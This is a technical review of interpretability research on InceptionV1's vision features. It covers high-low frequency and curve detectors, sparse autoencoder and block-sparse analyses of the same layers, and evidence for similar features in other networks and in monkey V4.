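A uniform texture, fine or coarse, cancels out because it excites the neuron on one side of the receptive field and inhibits it equally on the other. Fur across the whole receptive field would cancel in this way, so a second function such as detecting fur through many small weights is less likely. Some response to fur could remain, because the real factors are only nearly symmetric and the detectors have other inputs. The last two rows suggest another test. If both factors matter, removing the coarse texture from a drawing should weaken the response but not eliminate it.

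### From frequency changes to object boundaries

A camera often blurs the background behind an object in focus, so a change from fine to coarse texture is a useful clue that the object has ended. The neurons of mixed3b use the high-low frequency detectors mainly in this way. To find the neurons that depend on them most, Schubert's team ranked those of mixed3b by the combined size of their weights w from the whole family:

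√(Σ w²)

Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries, especially those of objects. Others detect bumps, divots, or shapes that resemble lines or curves, and there is at least one detector each for center-surround arrangements, patterns and textures. The team considered boundary detection by far the family's most important role. Eight is a more remarkable count if boundary detectors are rare in the layer. If 24 of the 480 neurons were boundary detectors, for example, a random 20 would include about one.

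The weights show why boundary detectors mostly ignore which side has the fine texture. The vertical boundary detector 3b:345 receives strong excitation from high-low frequency detectors facing both directions. It also takes input from detectors for edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines. Three other object boundary detectors, 3b:151, 3b:368 and 3b:376, also have very similar weights from high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways.

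The simplified detector above shows why the network might first distinguish the two directions and then discard the difference. Adding its activation to that of a neuron with the opposite wiring gives 2 whichever side has the finer texture, and 0 for a uniform texture. The complex Gabors of conv2d1 similarly respond to an edge of either polarity.

Without the ReLU, the two neurons would cancel, as they do in the expanded weights from conv2d2:89 to 3b:345. Similarly, according to *Visualizing Weights*, the basic method of factorizing a boundary detector's weights puts detectors for both directions into the same factor, which is then hard to analyze.

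Inhibition from the high-low frequency detectors can be informative too. These detectors excite 3b:314, a double boundary detector, where a boundary should be and inhibit it where the object should continue without one, so a change of frequency in the wrong place lowers its activation. Later layers, from mixed4a onward, also use these signs of boundaries and continuity to detect more complex shapes.

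These uses fit the label well, but they don't test which side has the higher frequency. A boundary detector that ignores this direction would work equally well if we swapped the labels of two opposite detectors. The evidence for the direction comes from the drawings and from the weights of the layer below.

### Exceptions and approximations

One input, conv2d2:181, does not fit the account neatly. It detects a contrast between two textures, so it already has spatial structure. If the high-low frequency detector 3a:70 used that structure, its map for this input should have a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the input contributes like an ordinary detector of fine texture, perhaps with slightly more excitation than inhibition overall.

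Schubert's team suggested that conv2d2:181 may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies. Drawings that fill the receptive field with one texture could test this. If the suggestion is right, the exception is harmless for the circuit, but it shows that a neuron's name may not describe what the next layer uses it for. The slight excess of excitation is also consistent with a small equivariant→equivariant contribution.

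The team found a similar pair of factors one layer further back, in conv2d1. This result is weaker because it relies on expanded weights that leave out the ReLU in conv2d2. The team acknowledged that this linear version is "not a great approximation" of the network's behavior.

Even the weights from conv2d2 are products of two sets of weights, because these detectors lie behind a bottleneck. A bottleneck separates the weights into combinations of neurons and spatial patterns, as the factorization does, so the team warned that it may partly explain why the factors look so clean. The team found similar factors in other networks without this bottleneck, so the bottleneck is unlikely to explain the basic pattern.

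The bottleneck is also too wide to force the result. Szegedy and colleagues gave this branch 96 bottleneck neurons for the 192 maps of conv2d2. The weight maps of six detectors contain only 6 × 9 = 54 positions, so their weights could vary in as many as 54 independent ways, which is within the bottleneck's limit of 96. The detectors could have used many different combinations of inputs, but two nearly opposite combinations describe much of their wiring. The bottleneck may still have helped training find shared inputs, and comparing the same network trained with and without it would show how much.

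## What dictionary learning finds in the same layers

Schubert's team factorized the weights from conv2d2 to one small family, the high-low frequency detectors, to find the combinations of neurons that feed it. Dictionary learning searches a whole layer for such combinations, using the layer's activations on photographs instead of its weights. It can therefore test whether single neurons were the right unit for the catalogue.

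### How a sparse autoencoder tests a neuron

At one position in an image, a layer's activations form a list x with one number for each neuron. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction in x. The constant b is the same for every image. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons. A set of weights followed by a ReLU computes the amounts, so none of them can be negative. Training adjusts these weights and the directions to minimize

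‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term is the error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total amount of all the features in use, so it favors explanations that need few of them. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty makes the method a test of neurons. In the earlier example of superposition, a dog produced the activations (3, 1) in neurons A and B. If the dictionary has one direction of length 1 for each neuron, representing the dog takes amounts of 3 and 1, for a total of 4. A single direction of length 1 that points towards (3, 1) needs an amount of only √10, or about 3.2, so training favors a dog feature that combines the two neurons. If only A responded to dogs, the activations would be (3, 0), and the direction of neuron A would need an amount of 3, which is the lowest possible total.

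A sparse autoencoder can learn directions that match individual neurons, which would be evidence that neurons are the right unit of analysis. Directions that combine several neurons are harder to interpret. The method produces a dictionary for any data, so these directions may result from the sparsity penalty rather than from how the network works.

### Five dictionaries for five layers

Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the five layers in the catalogue, with these settings:

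| Layer | Neurons used | λ | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all 64 | 0.0000001 | 2 |
| conv2d1 | all 64 | 0.000005 | 4 |
| conv2d2 | all 192 | 0.000005 | 4 |
| mixed3a | 128, in the 3×3 branch | 0.0000035 | 8 |
| mixed3b | 96, in the 5×5 branch | 0.0000035 | 8 |

The five dictionaries cover 544 of the 1,056 neurons because they include only one branch from each of the two mixed layers. Gorton reasoned that a feature probably stays within the branch whose filter size suits it best. This loses little for curves in mixed3b, since all the curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, but in mixed3a it leaves out the nine neurons that compare black and white with color.

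The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, and the autoencoders processed about 5 billion activations in total. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton saved computation by sampling positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations. The dictionaries therefore describe strong responses better than weak ones. If a neuron also responds weakly to a second kind of pattern, that response is less likely to get its own feature.

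Gorton interpreted each feature using feature visualization and photographs drawn at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the feature's highest activation. This avoids the main weakness of the catalogue, where many labels rest on the strongest examples. But Gorton describes the paper as a very early report. Gorton believes its examples are typical but did not try to show this systematically.

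### Neurons that come apart

Olah's team could not place neuron conv2d1:44 in any family. Gorton found that it contributes to features for brightness gradients at various orientations, color contrast and complex Gabors. One of these features, number 196, responds fairly selectively to a gradual change in brightness, and conv2d1:44 contributes the most to it. At least one of the catalogue's unclassified neurons therefore seems to be a shared component of several ordinary early-vision features. It is also a neuron with several meanings in the second layer, where such neurons should still be uncommon.

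Neuron 3b:376, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, had looked easier to understand. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one, both at the same orientation.

This second split is weaker evidence that the original neuron had more than one meaning. Brightness gradients and color contrasts are different patterns, but a furry boundary is a kind of boundary. Boundary detectors in mixed3b add up many signs that an object has ended, and fur on one side could be one of them. If furry boundaries are common enough in photographs, the penalty favors giving them a separate feature, even if later layers use the neuron's activation as a single measure of how likely a boundary is.

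Fur was also the most plausible second function for the curve detectors, which are in the same branch as 3b:376. Finding a curve feature and a fur feature that share 3b:379 would have challenged the claim that this neuron has one meaning. Gorton reports features that closely match the known curve neurons, but the comparison uses drawn curves, which contain no fur.

### Curves at the missing orientations

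The ten curve detectors leave gaps in the range of curve orientations. Gorton repeated the Circuits team's experiment with drawn curves, measuring features as well as neurons, and found curve features that respond most strongly to orientations in several of these gaps.

A new feature can describe activity that was already visible in known neurons, so finding one doesn't necessarily mean that the network has more curve detectors than the Circuits team counted. In the earlier example of ten evenly spaced detectors, a curve halfway between two preferred orientations excites both neighbors to 67% of their maximum. Describing this with the two neurons takes activations that sum to 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.34, while a single direction that combines both neurons equally takes an activation of 0.67 × √2, or about 0.95. Training favors the smaller total, so if such curves are common, it will tend to create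 a feature for them, even though the two neurons already determined the orientation between them.

The new features show that activity in the layer distinguishes curves whose orientations fall in the gaps between the ten named detectors. This supports a version of the family claim, in which the population of neurons covers more orientations than those ten detectors do on their own. The features don't show that any later neuron uses the missing orientation as a unit. Showing that would require removing one of the new features from the activations and measuring the effect on, for example, the circle detectors of mixed4a.

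The heights of the new peaks are hard to compare with those of the old ones. Gorton plots each response in standard deviations, as the Circuits team did, and this makes peaks taller for features that are rarely active. Suppose one detector has an activation of 1 in 10% of cases and another in 1% of cases, and both are otherwise zero. Their standard deviations are 0.30 and about 0.10, so an activation of 1 is 3 standard deviations above average for the first and almost 10 for the second. The L1 penalty encourages rare activity, so curve features could have taller peaks than curve neurons without being any better at detecting curves.

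### A double curve detector under a stronger penalty

Gorton also examined one of the double curve detectors in mixed3b, 3b:359 (numbered 349 in a figure caption in one version of the paper). Three features account for most of the neuron. Two are curve detectors with one orientation each, and the third still responds to both curves.

Gorton suspected that the third feature, which responded to double curves, was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose.

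A stronger penalty tends to shrink all activations, so the fall alone would mean little. The simultaneous rise of the other two is more informative, as a small example shows. Suppose e is the double curve detector, p is another neuron that helps represent the left curve, and q is one that helps represent the right curve. A left curve produces the activations (1, 1, 0) in e, p and q, and a right curve produces (1, 0, 1).

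| In the image | Activations of e, p, q | Using only single-curve features | Using a double-curve feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left curve alone | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Right curve alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Both curves in one shape | (2, 1, 1) | 2.83 | 2.45 |

The last two columns give the total amount of all features needed. In the first two rows, the double-curve feature is the direction of e, and p or q is added separately. In the third row, it is one direction that points towards (2, 1, 1).

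If the two curves usually appear separately, a stronger penalty should favor the single-curve features, which is what Gorton observed. If the neuron mainly detected one shape containing both curves, a stronger penalty should have strengthened the double-curve feature instead. The result therefore favors superposition over a single combined shape, at least for this neuron. The example assumes that the contributions of the two curves add up, which the ReLUs in a real network do not guarantee.

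### Families across rotations and reflections

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has no information about which features are rotated copies of one another. The group crosscoder, Gorton's method of predicting the activations for 32 rotated and reflected images from those for the original, learns this relation during training:

f = ReLU(W x₀ + c), and a(gI) ≈ b(g) + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ(g) for every transformation g

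Here I is the image, x₀ = a(I) is the list of its activations, and a(gI) is the list for the transformed image. Each feature has 32 directions instead of one, which comes to 15,360 numbers per feature for the full layer of 480 neurons.

Rotating the image also moves the sampled position. To track that position, Gorton rotated each activation grid back by the same angle and used only positions inside a circle so that the image's corners would not interfere.

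Gorton used the 32 directions, with rotations in steps of 22.5°, to find that curve features repeat only after 360° and a line feature, number 295, after 180°. A pattern that looks the same after a 180° turn should have matching feature directions at 0° and 180°, as feature 295 did. The model had no information about which features were lines.

One of the feature clusters that largely matched the hand-made families contained both divots and corners, with shapes ranging gradually from angular to curved. A person sorting those neurons into two families would have had to choose where to divide them.

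Gorton reports that an ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained on all of mixed3b, separated the families less clearly, although its curve features showed some internal structure. The comparison is biased toward the crosscoder because the two maps used different measures of similarity. The crosscoder's map treated two features as alike if any rotation or reflection made them match, so it grouped curves of all orientations almost by definition. The autoencoder's map compared features only in their original orientations. The crosscoder's measure doesn't explain why curves stay apart from, say, fur, so that separation is better evidence for the families.

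A fairer comparison would give the ordinary features the same help. Gorton had tried something similar, recording how each feature of an ordinary autoencoder responds to every transformed version of many images. The paper describes this method but not its results.

### One block for every orientation

The analyses so far divide curves among separate detectors, either ten neurons or a larger number of features. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the network represents curve orientation as one continuous quantity. Nick Cammarata, the first author of *Curve Detectors*, is a co-author of this paper.

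One proposal is that a layer's activations are a sum of points from a few feature manifolds, which are continuous, low-dimensional shapes. An example is a loop whose points represent orientations. The loop is one-dimensional because one angle specifies a point on it, but it takes at least two directions in activation space to contain it. A single sparse autoencoder feature has only one direction, so it cannot contain the loop by itself.

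The block-sparse featurizers in the paper therefore replace each direction with a block of directions. In the version applied to InceptionV1, which the paper calls Grassmannian, each block g contains b perpendicular directions of length 1, the rows of a matrix D(g). The block's code is

z(g) = γ · x · D(g)ᵀ

where γ is one positive number shared by all blocks. The featurizer keeps the k blocks with the longest codes, sets the rest to zero, and adds up the contributions z(g) · D(g) of those it kept. Training minimizes the error of this sum. There is no ReLU on the individual numbers in z(g), because discarding negative values would cut away part of the block's space.

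A block with two directions might encode a curve at orientation θ as (r cos θ, r sin θ). The length r would then measure how clearly a curve is present, and the angle would be the curve's orientation. A sparse autoencoder gives only one number per feature, so it has to represent orientation through which features are active.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data built from 128 known factors in 128 dimensions. Half the factors were single directions and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres, with four factors present at a time. The best-matching single block recovered 93–97% of a factor's variance on average, compared with 99% for a method given the list of factors present. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, even though the researchers allowed it as many features per factor as the factor had dimensions. The data fit the method's assumption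 about structure, so this result shows only that the method works when that assumption is right.

In InceptionV1, dictionary learning found a single block that was active for drawn curves at every orientation. The paper calls this curve manifold previously undiscovered, but Gorton had already noted evidence for one in the crosscoder paper, citing a 2024 post.

The block had 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs. The researchers chose this size to see how many dimensions the curves would occupy. The responses of ten neurons can occupy at most ten dimensions, so the block has enough room for all ten curve detectors. It would have been more surprising if a block of two or three dimensions had covered every orientation. The block could also represent patterns other than curves, but the tests reported for it use only drawn curves.

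### Higher modes, and a control for noise

To see how the block encodes orientation, Fel and colleagues turned the drawn curve through a full circle and divided the block's contribution m(θ) into Fourier modes:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (A(ω) cos ωθ + B(ω) sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, ...

A(ω) and B(ω) are fixed vectors that span a plane. As the curve makes one full turn, the contribution of mode ω goes around in that plane ω times. The first mode distinguishes all orientations, the second has the same value for orientations 180° apart, and the third repeats every 120°.

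The first three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because enough Fourier modes can reproduce any response, including random noise. The researchers therefore ran a control, described in an appendix. They kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block.

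| Share of variance, % | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Response recovered by the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control: first mode alone | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Control: first mode and noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The second and third modes are more than 300 times as strong as in the control with noise. They are also stronger in the network's response than in the block's, so the block did not create them. Fel and colleagues conclude that the network's response contains genuine periodic structure, and the control supports this.

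But the control is weak. It used 1,800 orientations, so the noise spreads its variance over about 900 modes and each mode holds almost none of it. Real neurons have smooth tuning curves, which concentrate their variance in the first few modes, so any family of neurons with ordinary bell-shaped tuning would pass the test.

### From a circle to separate neurons

A pure circle, with no higher modes, can produce separately tuned neurons if each neuron has a threshold. Suppose an early layer represents orientation as the point (cos θ, sin θ). A neuron that prefers orientation φ can take a weighted sum of these two numbers, with weights cos φ and sin φ, which equals cos(θ − φ). With a bias of −0.7 and a ReLU, its activation is

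a = max(0, cos(θ − φ) − 0.7)

The table shows three such neurons with preferred orientations 36° apart, the spacing of ten detectors around a circle.

| Orientation of the curve | Neuron preferring 0° | Neuron preferring 36° | Neuron preferring 72° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 18° | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 36° | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 54° | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

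Each neuron is inactive for about three quarters of the circle, and different neurons become active in turn as the curve rotates. On a radial tuning curve, ten of these neurons would form ten separate lobes, although they all take the same two numbers as input.

The threshold also creates higher modes. Without the bias and the ReLU, each neuron's response would be a pure cosine, with all its variance in the first mode. Adding them spreads the variance so that the first four modes hold 47%, 32%, 15% and 5%. These figures are fairly close to the 43.6%, 25.9%, 16.8% and 7.4% that Fel and colleagues measured before the block, although the threshold of 0.7 is an arbitrary choice. A family of separately tuned neurons would therefore be expected to produce roughly these higher modes, which don't have to carry any information about a curve beyond its orientation.

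The higher modes can still be useful to later layers. A neuron that uses only the first mode, cos θ, responds to curves up to 90° on either side of its preferred orientation, whereas the sum cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ falls to zero at 45°. With access to the higher modes, a later neuron can select a narrower range of curves through its weights alone.

### Are the separate detectors an artifact?

Fel and colleagues argue that neurons and sparse-autoencoder features both give a fractured view of one manifold. They call the large number of curve features "an artifact of the featurizer—not a property of the network".

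The number of curve features a sparse autoencoder learns depends on the size of its dictionary and the strength of its sparsity penalty, so counting Gorton's curve features would not give the number of curve detectors in InceptionV1. If the activations lie on a circle in a plane and the dictionary has evenly spaced directions around it, a point halfway between two neighboring directions requires the largest total feature activation. That total is 1.41 times the point's length with 4 directions, 1.08 times with 8 and 1.02 times with 16. Adding more features always reduces the penalty.

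The argument is much weaker for the ten neurons. An appendix to *Structuring Sparsity* explains the division of curves among separate detectors as the best solution for a method that penalizes every active direction, and applies this explanation to both the neurons and the features. But InceptionV1 learned the neurons while reducing its classification error, without a featurizer. Each neuron has its own bias, its own ReLU that sets negative values to zero, and its own weights in the next layer. Rotating the activations within the curve block before the ReLU would preserve the information in the block, but the ReLU would then remove different parts of it, and later layers would receive different values. Bökman and Kahl similarly show that the ReLU allows neurons to be reordered or rescaled, but not freely mixed.

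The ten detectors are therefore a property of the network, even if they all represent positions on one loop. The thresholded circle shows that the two descriptions are compatible. The whole family represents the manifold, which the network computes and uses through the individual neurons. A researcher could use the block to find a curve's orientation, but would still need the individual curve neurons and their weights to explain why a circle detector fired.

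It is also possible to ask which description is shorter. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to transmit a layer's activations at a chosen accuracy, including the bits that specify which features are active:

total = active blocks + their codes + remaining error + share of the dictionary

Blocks can greatly reduce the bits needed for the first item. Specifying one of 100 four-direction blocks takes 6.6 bits, whereas specifying four separate directions out of 400 takes 30 bits. In DINOv3, a much newer vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave a shorter description than single directions. The paper doesn't report description lengths for InceptionV1, where they could be used to compare the curve block with the ten neurons and with Gorton's features. It also doesn't report moving the network's activations along the curve loop to see whether later circle or spiral detectors change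 as predicted, although the researchers did steer an image generator by moving within its blocks.

### Curves that supposedly repeat after half a turn

Fel and colleagues also use the second mode to explain an older observation, which they credit to Olah's team, that certain families of curve detectors repeat after 180° instead of 360°. They write that these neurons read from the second mode.

Olah and colleagues write that some families repeat after 180° because of symmetry, but they do not say this of curves. In the accompanying figure, the families that repeat appear to be edge and line detectors. The text describes the curve detectors as ten rotated copies spread over a full circle. This fits the geometry, since half a turn leaves a line unchanged but makes a curve bend the other way. Gorton's crosscoder showed the same difference between curves and lines without using the catalogue's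 labels.

A neuron that depended only on the second mode would respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated 180°, so its response would not indicate which way the curve bends. It would be more like a line detector than a curve detector. The second mode might help describe the early curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a, whose tuning curves have a weak second response 180° from the main one. The ten curve detectors of mixed3b, which the paper aims to reinterpret, lack this second response.

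## The same features in other networks and in animal vision

All the curve detectors described so far belong to one trained network. They could have resulted from chance, the network's bottlenecks or its untidy early training, and the people who named them may have been influenced by years of looking at that network. Finding the same families in other networks or in animals would make these explanations less likely.

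Olah and colleagues suggest that similar features, connected by similar circuits, form in different models and for different tasks. They call this claim universality and present it as speculative. If it holds, a catalogue of visual features made for one network would help researchers study many others, like a periodic table. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time, and that work would be less useful if the models were replaced every year.

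Finding the same neuron family in several networks is weak evidence that its neurons have only one meaning, because a family with two functions could recur as reliably as a family with one. Most of the networks below learned from ImageNet, so if using curve neurons for fur helps one of them, it probably helps the others too.

### Curves and frequency changes in other convolutional networks

*Zoom In* shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Their designs differ considerably. AlexNet has only eight main layers, VGG19 stacks many layers of small filters, and ResNetV2-50 repeatedly adds earlier activations to later ones. The *Zoom In* team also saw some of the same low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365, and in plain convolutional networks it trained from scratch. The paper reports curve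 detectors in "every non-trivial vision model we've carefully examined".

Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. For the other networks they offer mainly pictures of neurons, not the seven kinds of evidence they collected for InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had matched neurons across networks by correlating their responses, but a sceptic could object that correlated neurons may still detect different things. For example, a neuron for fur texture in one network could correlate strongly with a neuron for dog bodies in another. Olah and colleagues would like to see researchers first establish what several features detect in many networks, then show that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each.

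*High-Low Frequency Detectors* goes some way towards this for its own family. It measures depth as a layer's index divided by the number of layers, and finds the detectors at similar depths in four networks:

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | about 29% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

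All of these are single neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate those in InceptionV1. The preferred orientations vary slightly between networks, but each network's family covers the full circle. The agreement in depth is less precise than it looks, because moving one layer up or down in AlexNet would change its depth figure by more than ten percentage points. The evidence from other training data is also weaker, because in a copy of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the team found only candidates for the family, facing three directions.

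The detectors are also wired similarly in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. When Schubert's team factorized the weights into the detectors in each network, it again found two factors with nearly opposite spatial patterns. In every network, images optimized for one factor showed fine texture, and images optimized for the other showed coarse texture. The opposite spatial patterns alone are weak evidence because the method favors them, but it does not guarantee the difference in texture. The networks closely match in both what the neurons detect and how the network computes it.

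Another laboratory seems to have found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, though it didn't call them that. Entezari and Bair's preprint, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, appeared in December 2019, three months before *Zoom In*. They were looking for an artificial counterpart to cells in monkeys that prefer blurred shapes. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, they found units that respond to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one, such as an insect in focus against a soft background. The images that suppressed these units most had the opposite arrangement, with texture on the side where the unit prefers blur. High-low frequency detectors are wired to be excited and suppressed by the same arrangements.

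Entezari and Bair's drawn stimuli missed most of these units. They showed the network 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur and looked for units whose average response at some intermediate level exceeded every response to the sharpest and the most blurred shapes. Seven of the layer's 256 units passed, but only one of them detected blur boundaries. Blurring a whole shape raises a blur-boundary detector's response on one side of its receptive field and lowers it on the other, so its total response may never peak at an intermediate level.

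The researchers therefore inspected all 256 units by eye, using the natural image patches that most excited and suppressed each one. They judged that 36 units (14%) were mainly blur boundary detectors and that another 16 (6%) had this as a secondary role. The high-low frequency family makes up 6% of InceptionV1's mixed3a, but the two counts are hard to compare because the AlexNet labels are subjective and fairly generous. One of these 52 AlexNet units preferred small red objects against a plain whitish background, where color may matter as much as texture. Even so, two groups with different methods and aims noticed a similar and rather unexpected kind of neuron, so the family is unlikely to be a product of one team's expectations.

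### A network with built-in rotated copies

Olah and colleagues also tested whether the families would reappear in a network constrained to be rotationally symmetric. They trained a model, roughly inspired by InceptionV1, in which half the neurons come in 16 rotated copies, 22.5° apart, and the other half respond identically however the image is rotated. The copies share weights, so the network's weights are symmetric by design, while InceptionV1's are only approximately symmetric.

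In the layer that corresponds to mixed3b, the researchers found counterparts of four large families: curve detectors, boundary detectors, divot detectors and oriented fur detectors. They had put no effort into tuning the model, and its accuracy on test images was "abysmal".

This network's design would produce 16 copies of any pattern, so its complete rings of orientations are not evidence of anything. But the design does not determine which patterns the network learns, and training could have produced textures and corners but no curves. Olah and colleagues therefore count the appearance of curves as a successful prediction and a useful check on whether they had been fooling themselves.

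The argument is reasonable, but the same people named the original neurons and recognized their counterparts. Anyone who searches a layer for something like a divot detector has many neurons to choose from. A stricter test would ask someone who had never seen the catalogue to sort the new network's neurons. Curve detectors evidently don't require a network that classifies well, since this one had poor accuracy. That makes them look like a robust product of training on photographs, but the experiment can't show that a good classifier needs them.

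### Learned directions in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others, instead of sliding small filters across the image as a convolutional network does. This makes it a harder test of universality than another convolutional network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to all layers of three vision transformers. One was trained with category labels, CLIP with captions, and DINOv2 with neither. The researchers annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

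The second layer of the model trained on labels contains features that respond to curves. When the Circuits team's radial tuning curve measurements were repeated on these features, each one responded consistently at one angle, and together the features covered the whole circle.

These features are learned directions, so the result does not mean that the transformer has curve neurons. In a blind comparison with 640 examples per layer, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the learned features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. The autoencoders of the 2025 study describe the transformer's residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results. No ReLU acts on the separate curve features there, so their number and the borders between them may come from the autoencoder. This makes Fel and colleagues' objection, that a dictionary can break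 one continuous loop of orientations into separate features, more serious here than for InceptionV1's ten neurons.

Dividing the image into patches also creates a limitation that InceptionV1 doesn't have. A feature for L-shaped corners in the transformer's first layer responds when the corner fits well within a patch, but not when the same corner is split across several. If the curve features share this weakness, they depend much more on position than a convolutional curve detector does. The curve features match InceptionV1's well in orientation, but the tuning curves don't cover radius, color or wiring, for which the evidence in InceptionV1 is much richer.

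### Two sizes in one channel of ResNet18

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied single channels, not learned directions. In InceptionV1, larger copies of a pattern usually appear in later layers. ResNet18 can combine two sizes in one channel because each of its blocks adds its input to its own result:

output = ReLU(input + result)

If the input responds to a small version of a pattern and the block's result responds to a larger version, their sum responds to both.

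To find such channels, Longon optimized an image for each channel's input and doubled the image's size. A channel passed if the enlarged image activated the block's result more than the original did, and if the channel's final output responded about equally (within a factor of 1.5) to the images optimized for the input and for the result. In two blocks in the middle of the network, 23 and 46 channels passed, about 18% of the channels in each block. One of them responds most strongly to what Longon calls a complex curve, which is smaller at the input and larger in the block's result.

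Longon then replaced the activity of these channels with its average and measured how well the network classified enlarged photographs. Relative to the fall on normal-size photographs, accuracy fell slightly but consistently more than when Longon did the same to randomly chosen channels. Longon describes the findings as tentative. Any increase in the block's result, however slight, met the first criterion, and the criteria used only optimized images.

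The "complex curve" channel is only a loose match for the curve detectors, because its label comes from pictures and nobody has measured its tuning with drawn curves. The study is more useful as a warning that similar features can have different circuits. In InceptionV1, neurons that detect nested curves probably help the later detectors respond to curves of many radii. A residual network could achieve some of the same tolerance through the additions in its residual connections.

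### Color opponency depends on the architecture

Edges and color contrasts are the least controversial examples of features that recur. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) asked whether a network's design changes where neurons tuned to these features appear. They trained 2,490 small networks in nine settings, mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. In the main experiments, they varied the number of neurons in the second layer from 1 to 32 and the number of convolutional layers after it from zero to four.

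They classified single neurons automatically, using the response to a black image as a baseline. A neuron is spatially opponent if some gray striped pattern raises its response above the baseline and another lowers it below. It is color opponent if one hue raises the response above the baseline and another lowers it below, and double opponent if it is both spatially and color opponent. When the second layer was narrow, almost all its neurons were double opponent, while those in the next layer were mostly not opponent. Networks without this bottleneck did not show this division.

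Color opponency appears in many networks, but its location depends on the architecture. Architecture also affects how curve neurons are arranged. In InceptionV1 they cluster in one branch of mixed3b, so a network without branches could have curve neurons but not this arrangement.

The match with InceptionV1's color-contrast detectors is looser than the shared vocabulary suggests, because the hue test fills the whole image with one color. A perfectly balanced detector for orange on the left and blue on the right would respond to uniform orange with equal excitation and inhibition. Its response would stay at the baseline for every hue, and the test would not count it as color opponent. (A real detector is rarely so well balanced, and the test allows no tolerance, so even a tiny imbalance would change the verdict.)

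Harris and colleagues describe double-opponent cells in animals as responding strongly to color patterns and weakly or not at all to a uniform color. InceptionV1's detectors fit that description well. But the particular hues should not match closely, because color-opponent cells in an early stage of the monkey's visual pathway compare signals from the eye's light-sensitive cones, whereas the network receives red, green and blue pixel values. Harris and colleagues expect a network's opposing colors to line up with the extremes of those three values.

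### Curvature in monkey V4

The best-known biological counterparts of curve detectors are the V4 cells whose responses Pasupathy and Connor modeled as a bell-shaped function of curvature and angular position. Pospisil and colleagues ran the same shapes through AlexNet and fitted the same model to the responses of its 22,096 distinct units.

Judged only by how well the model fitted them, AlexNet units closely resembled V4 cells. From the second convolutional layer onward, the model fitted the typical unit slightly better than the typical V4 cell. After a correction for the randomness of the cells' responses, it fitted the typical V4 cell better, but the ranges of fit for units and cells still overlapped almost completely.

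Shifting the shapes revealed a difference between V4 cells and a unit in AlexNet. A V4 cell prefers largely the same shapes wherever they appear in its receptive field. For one cell, the responses before and after a shift of a sixth of the receptive field's width had a correlation of 0.97. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second convolutional layer seemed to prefer shapes with a sharp point at the upper left, and the model predicted its responses with a correlation of 0.78. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its preferences among the shapes bore almost no relation to the earlier ones.

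Tests with photographs showed that this was because unit 113 responded to lines at one orientation, and the shapes it had preferred happened to have long edges at that orientation. Most units like it in the second layer detected lines, combinations of lines or textures, whether or not these belonged to the outline of an object. In the third to fifth layers, more of the best-fitting units responded to parts of outlines, such as the lower edge of a dog's paw, the rounded top of a white dog's head, or the upward points of wolf ears and steeples. The typical unit was about as tolerant of shifts in position as the typical V4 cell only from the fifth layer onward.

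Pospisil's team also predicted each V4 cell's responses directly from a single AlexNet unit. The unit did better than the bell-shaped model for 53 of the 109 cells and worse for 56, and the difference was statistically significant for only 21. Single units in a network trained to classify photographs can therefore describe V4 cells about as well as a formula that neuroscientists designed for the purpose. Training matters, because tolerance of shifts was much lower in a copy of AlexNet with random weights.

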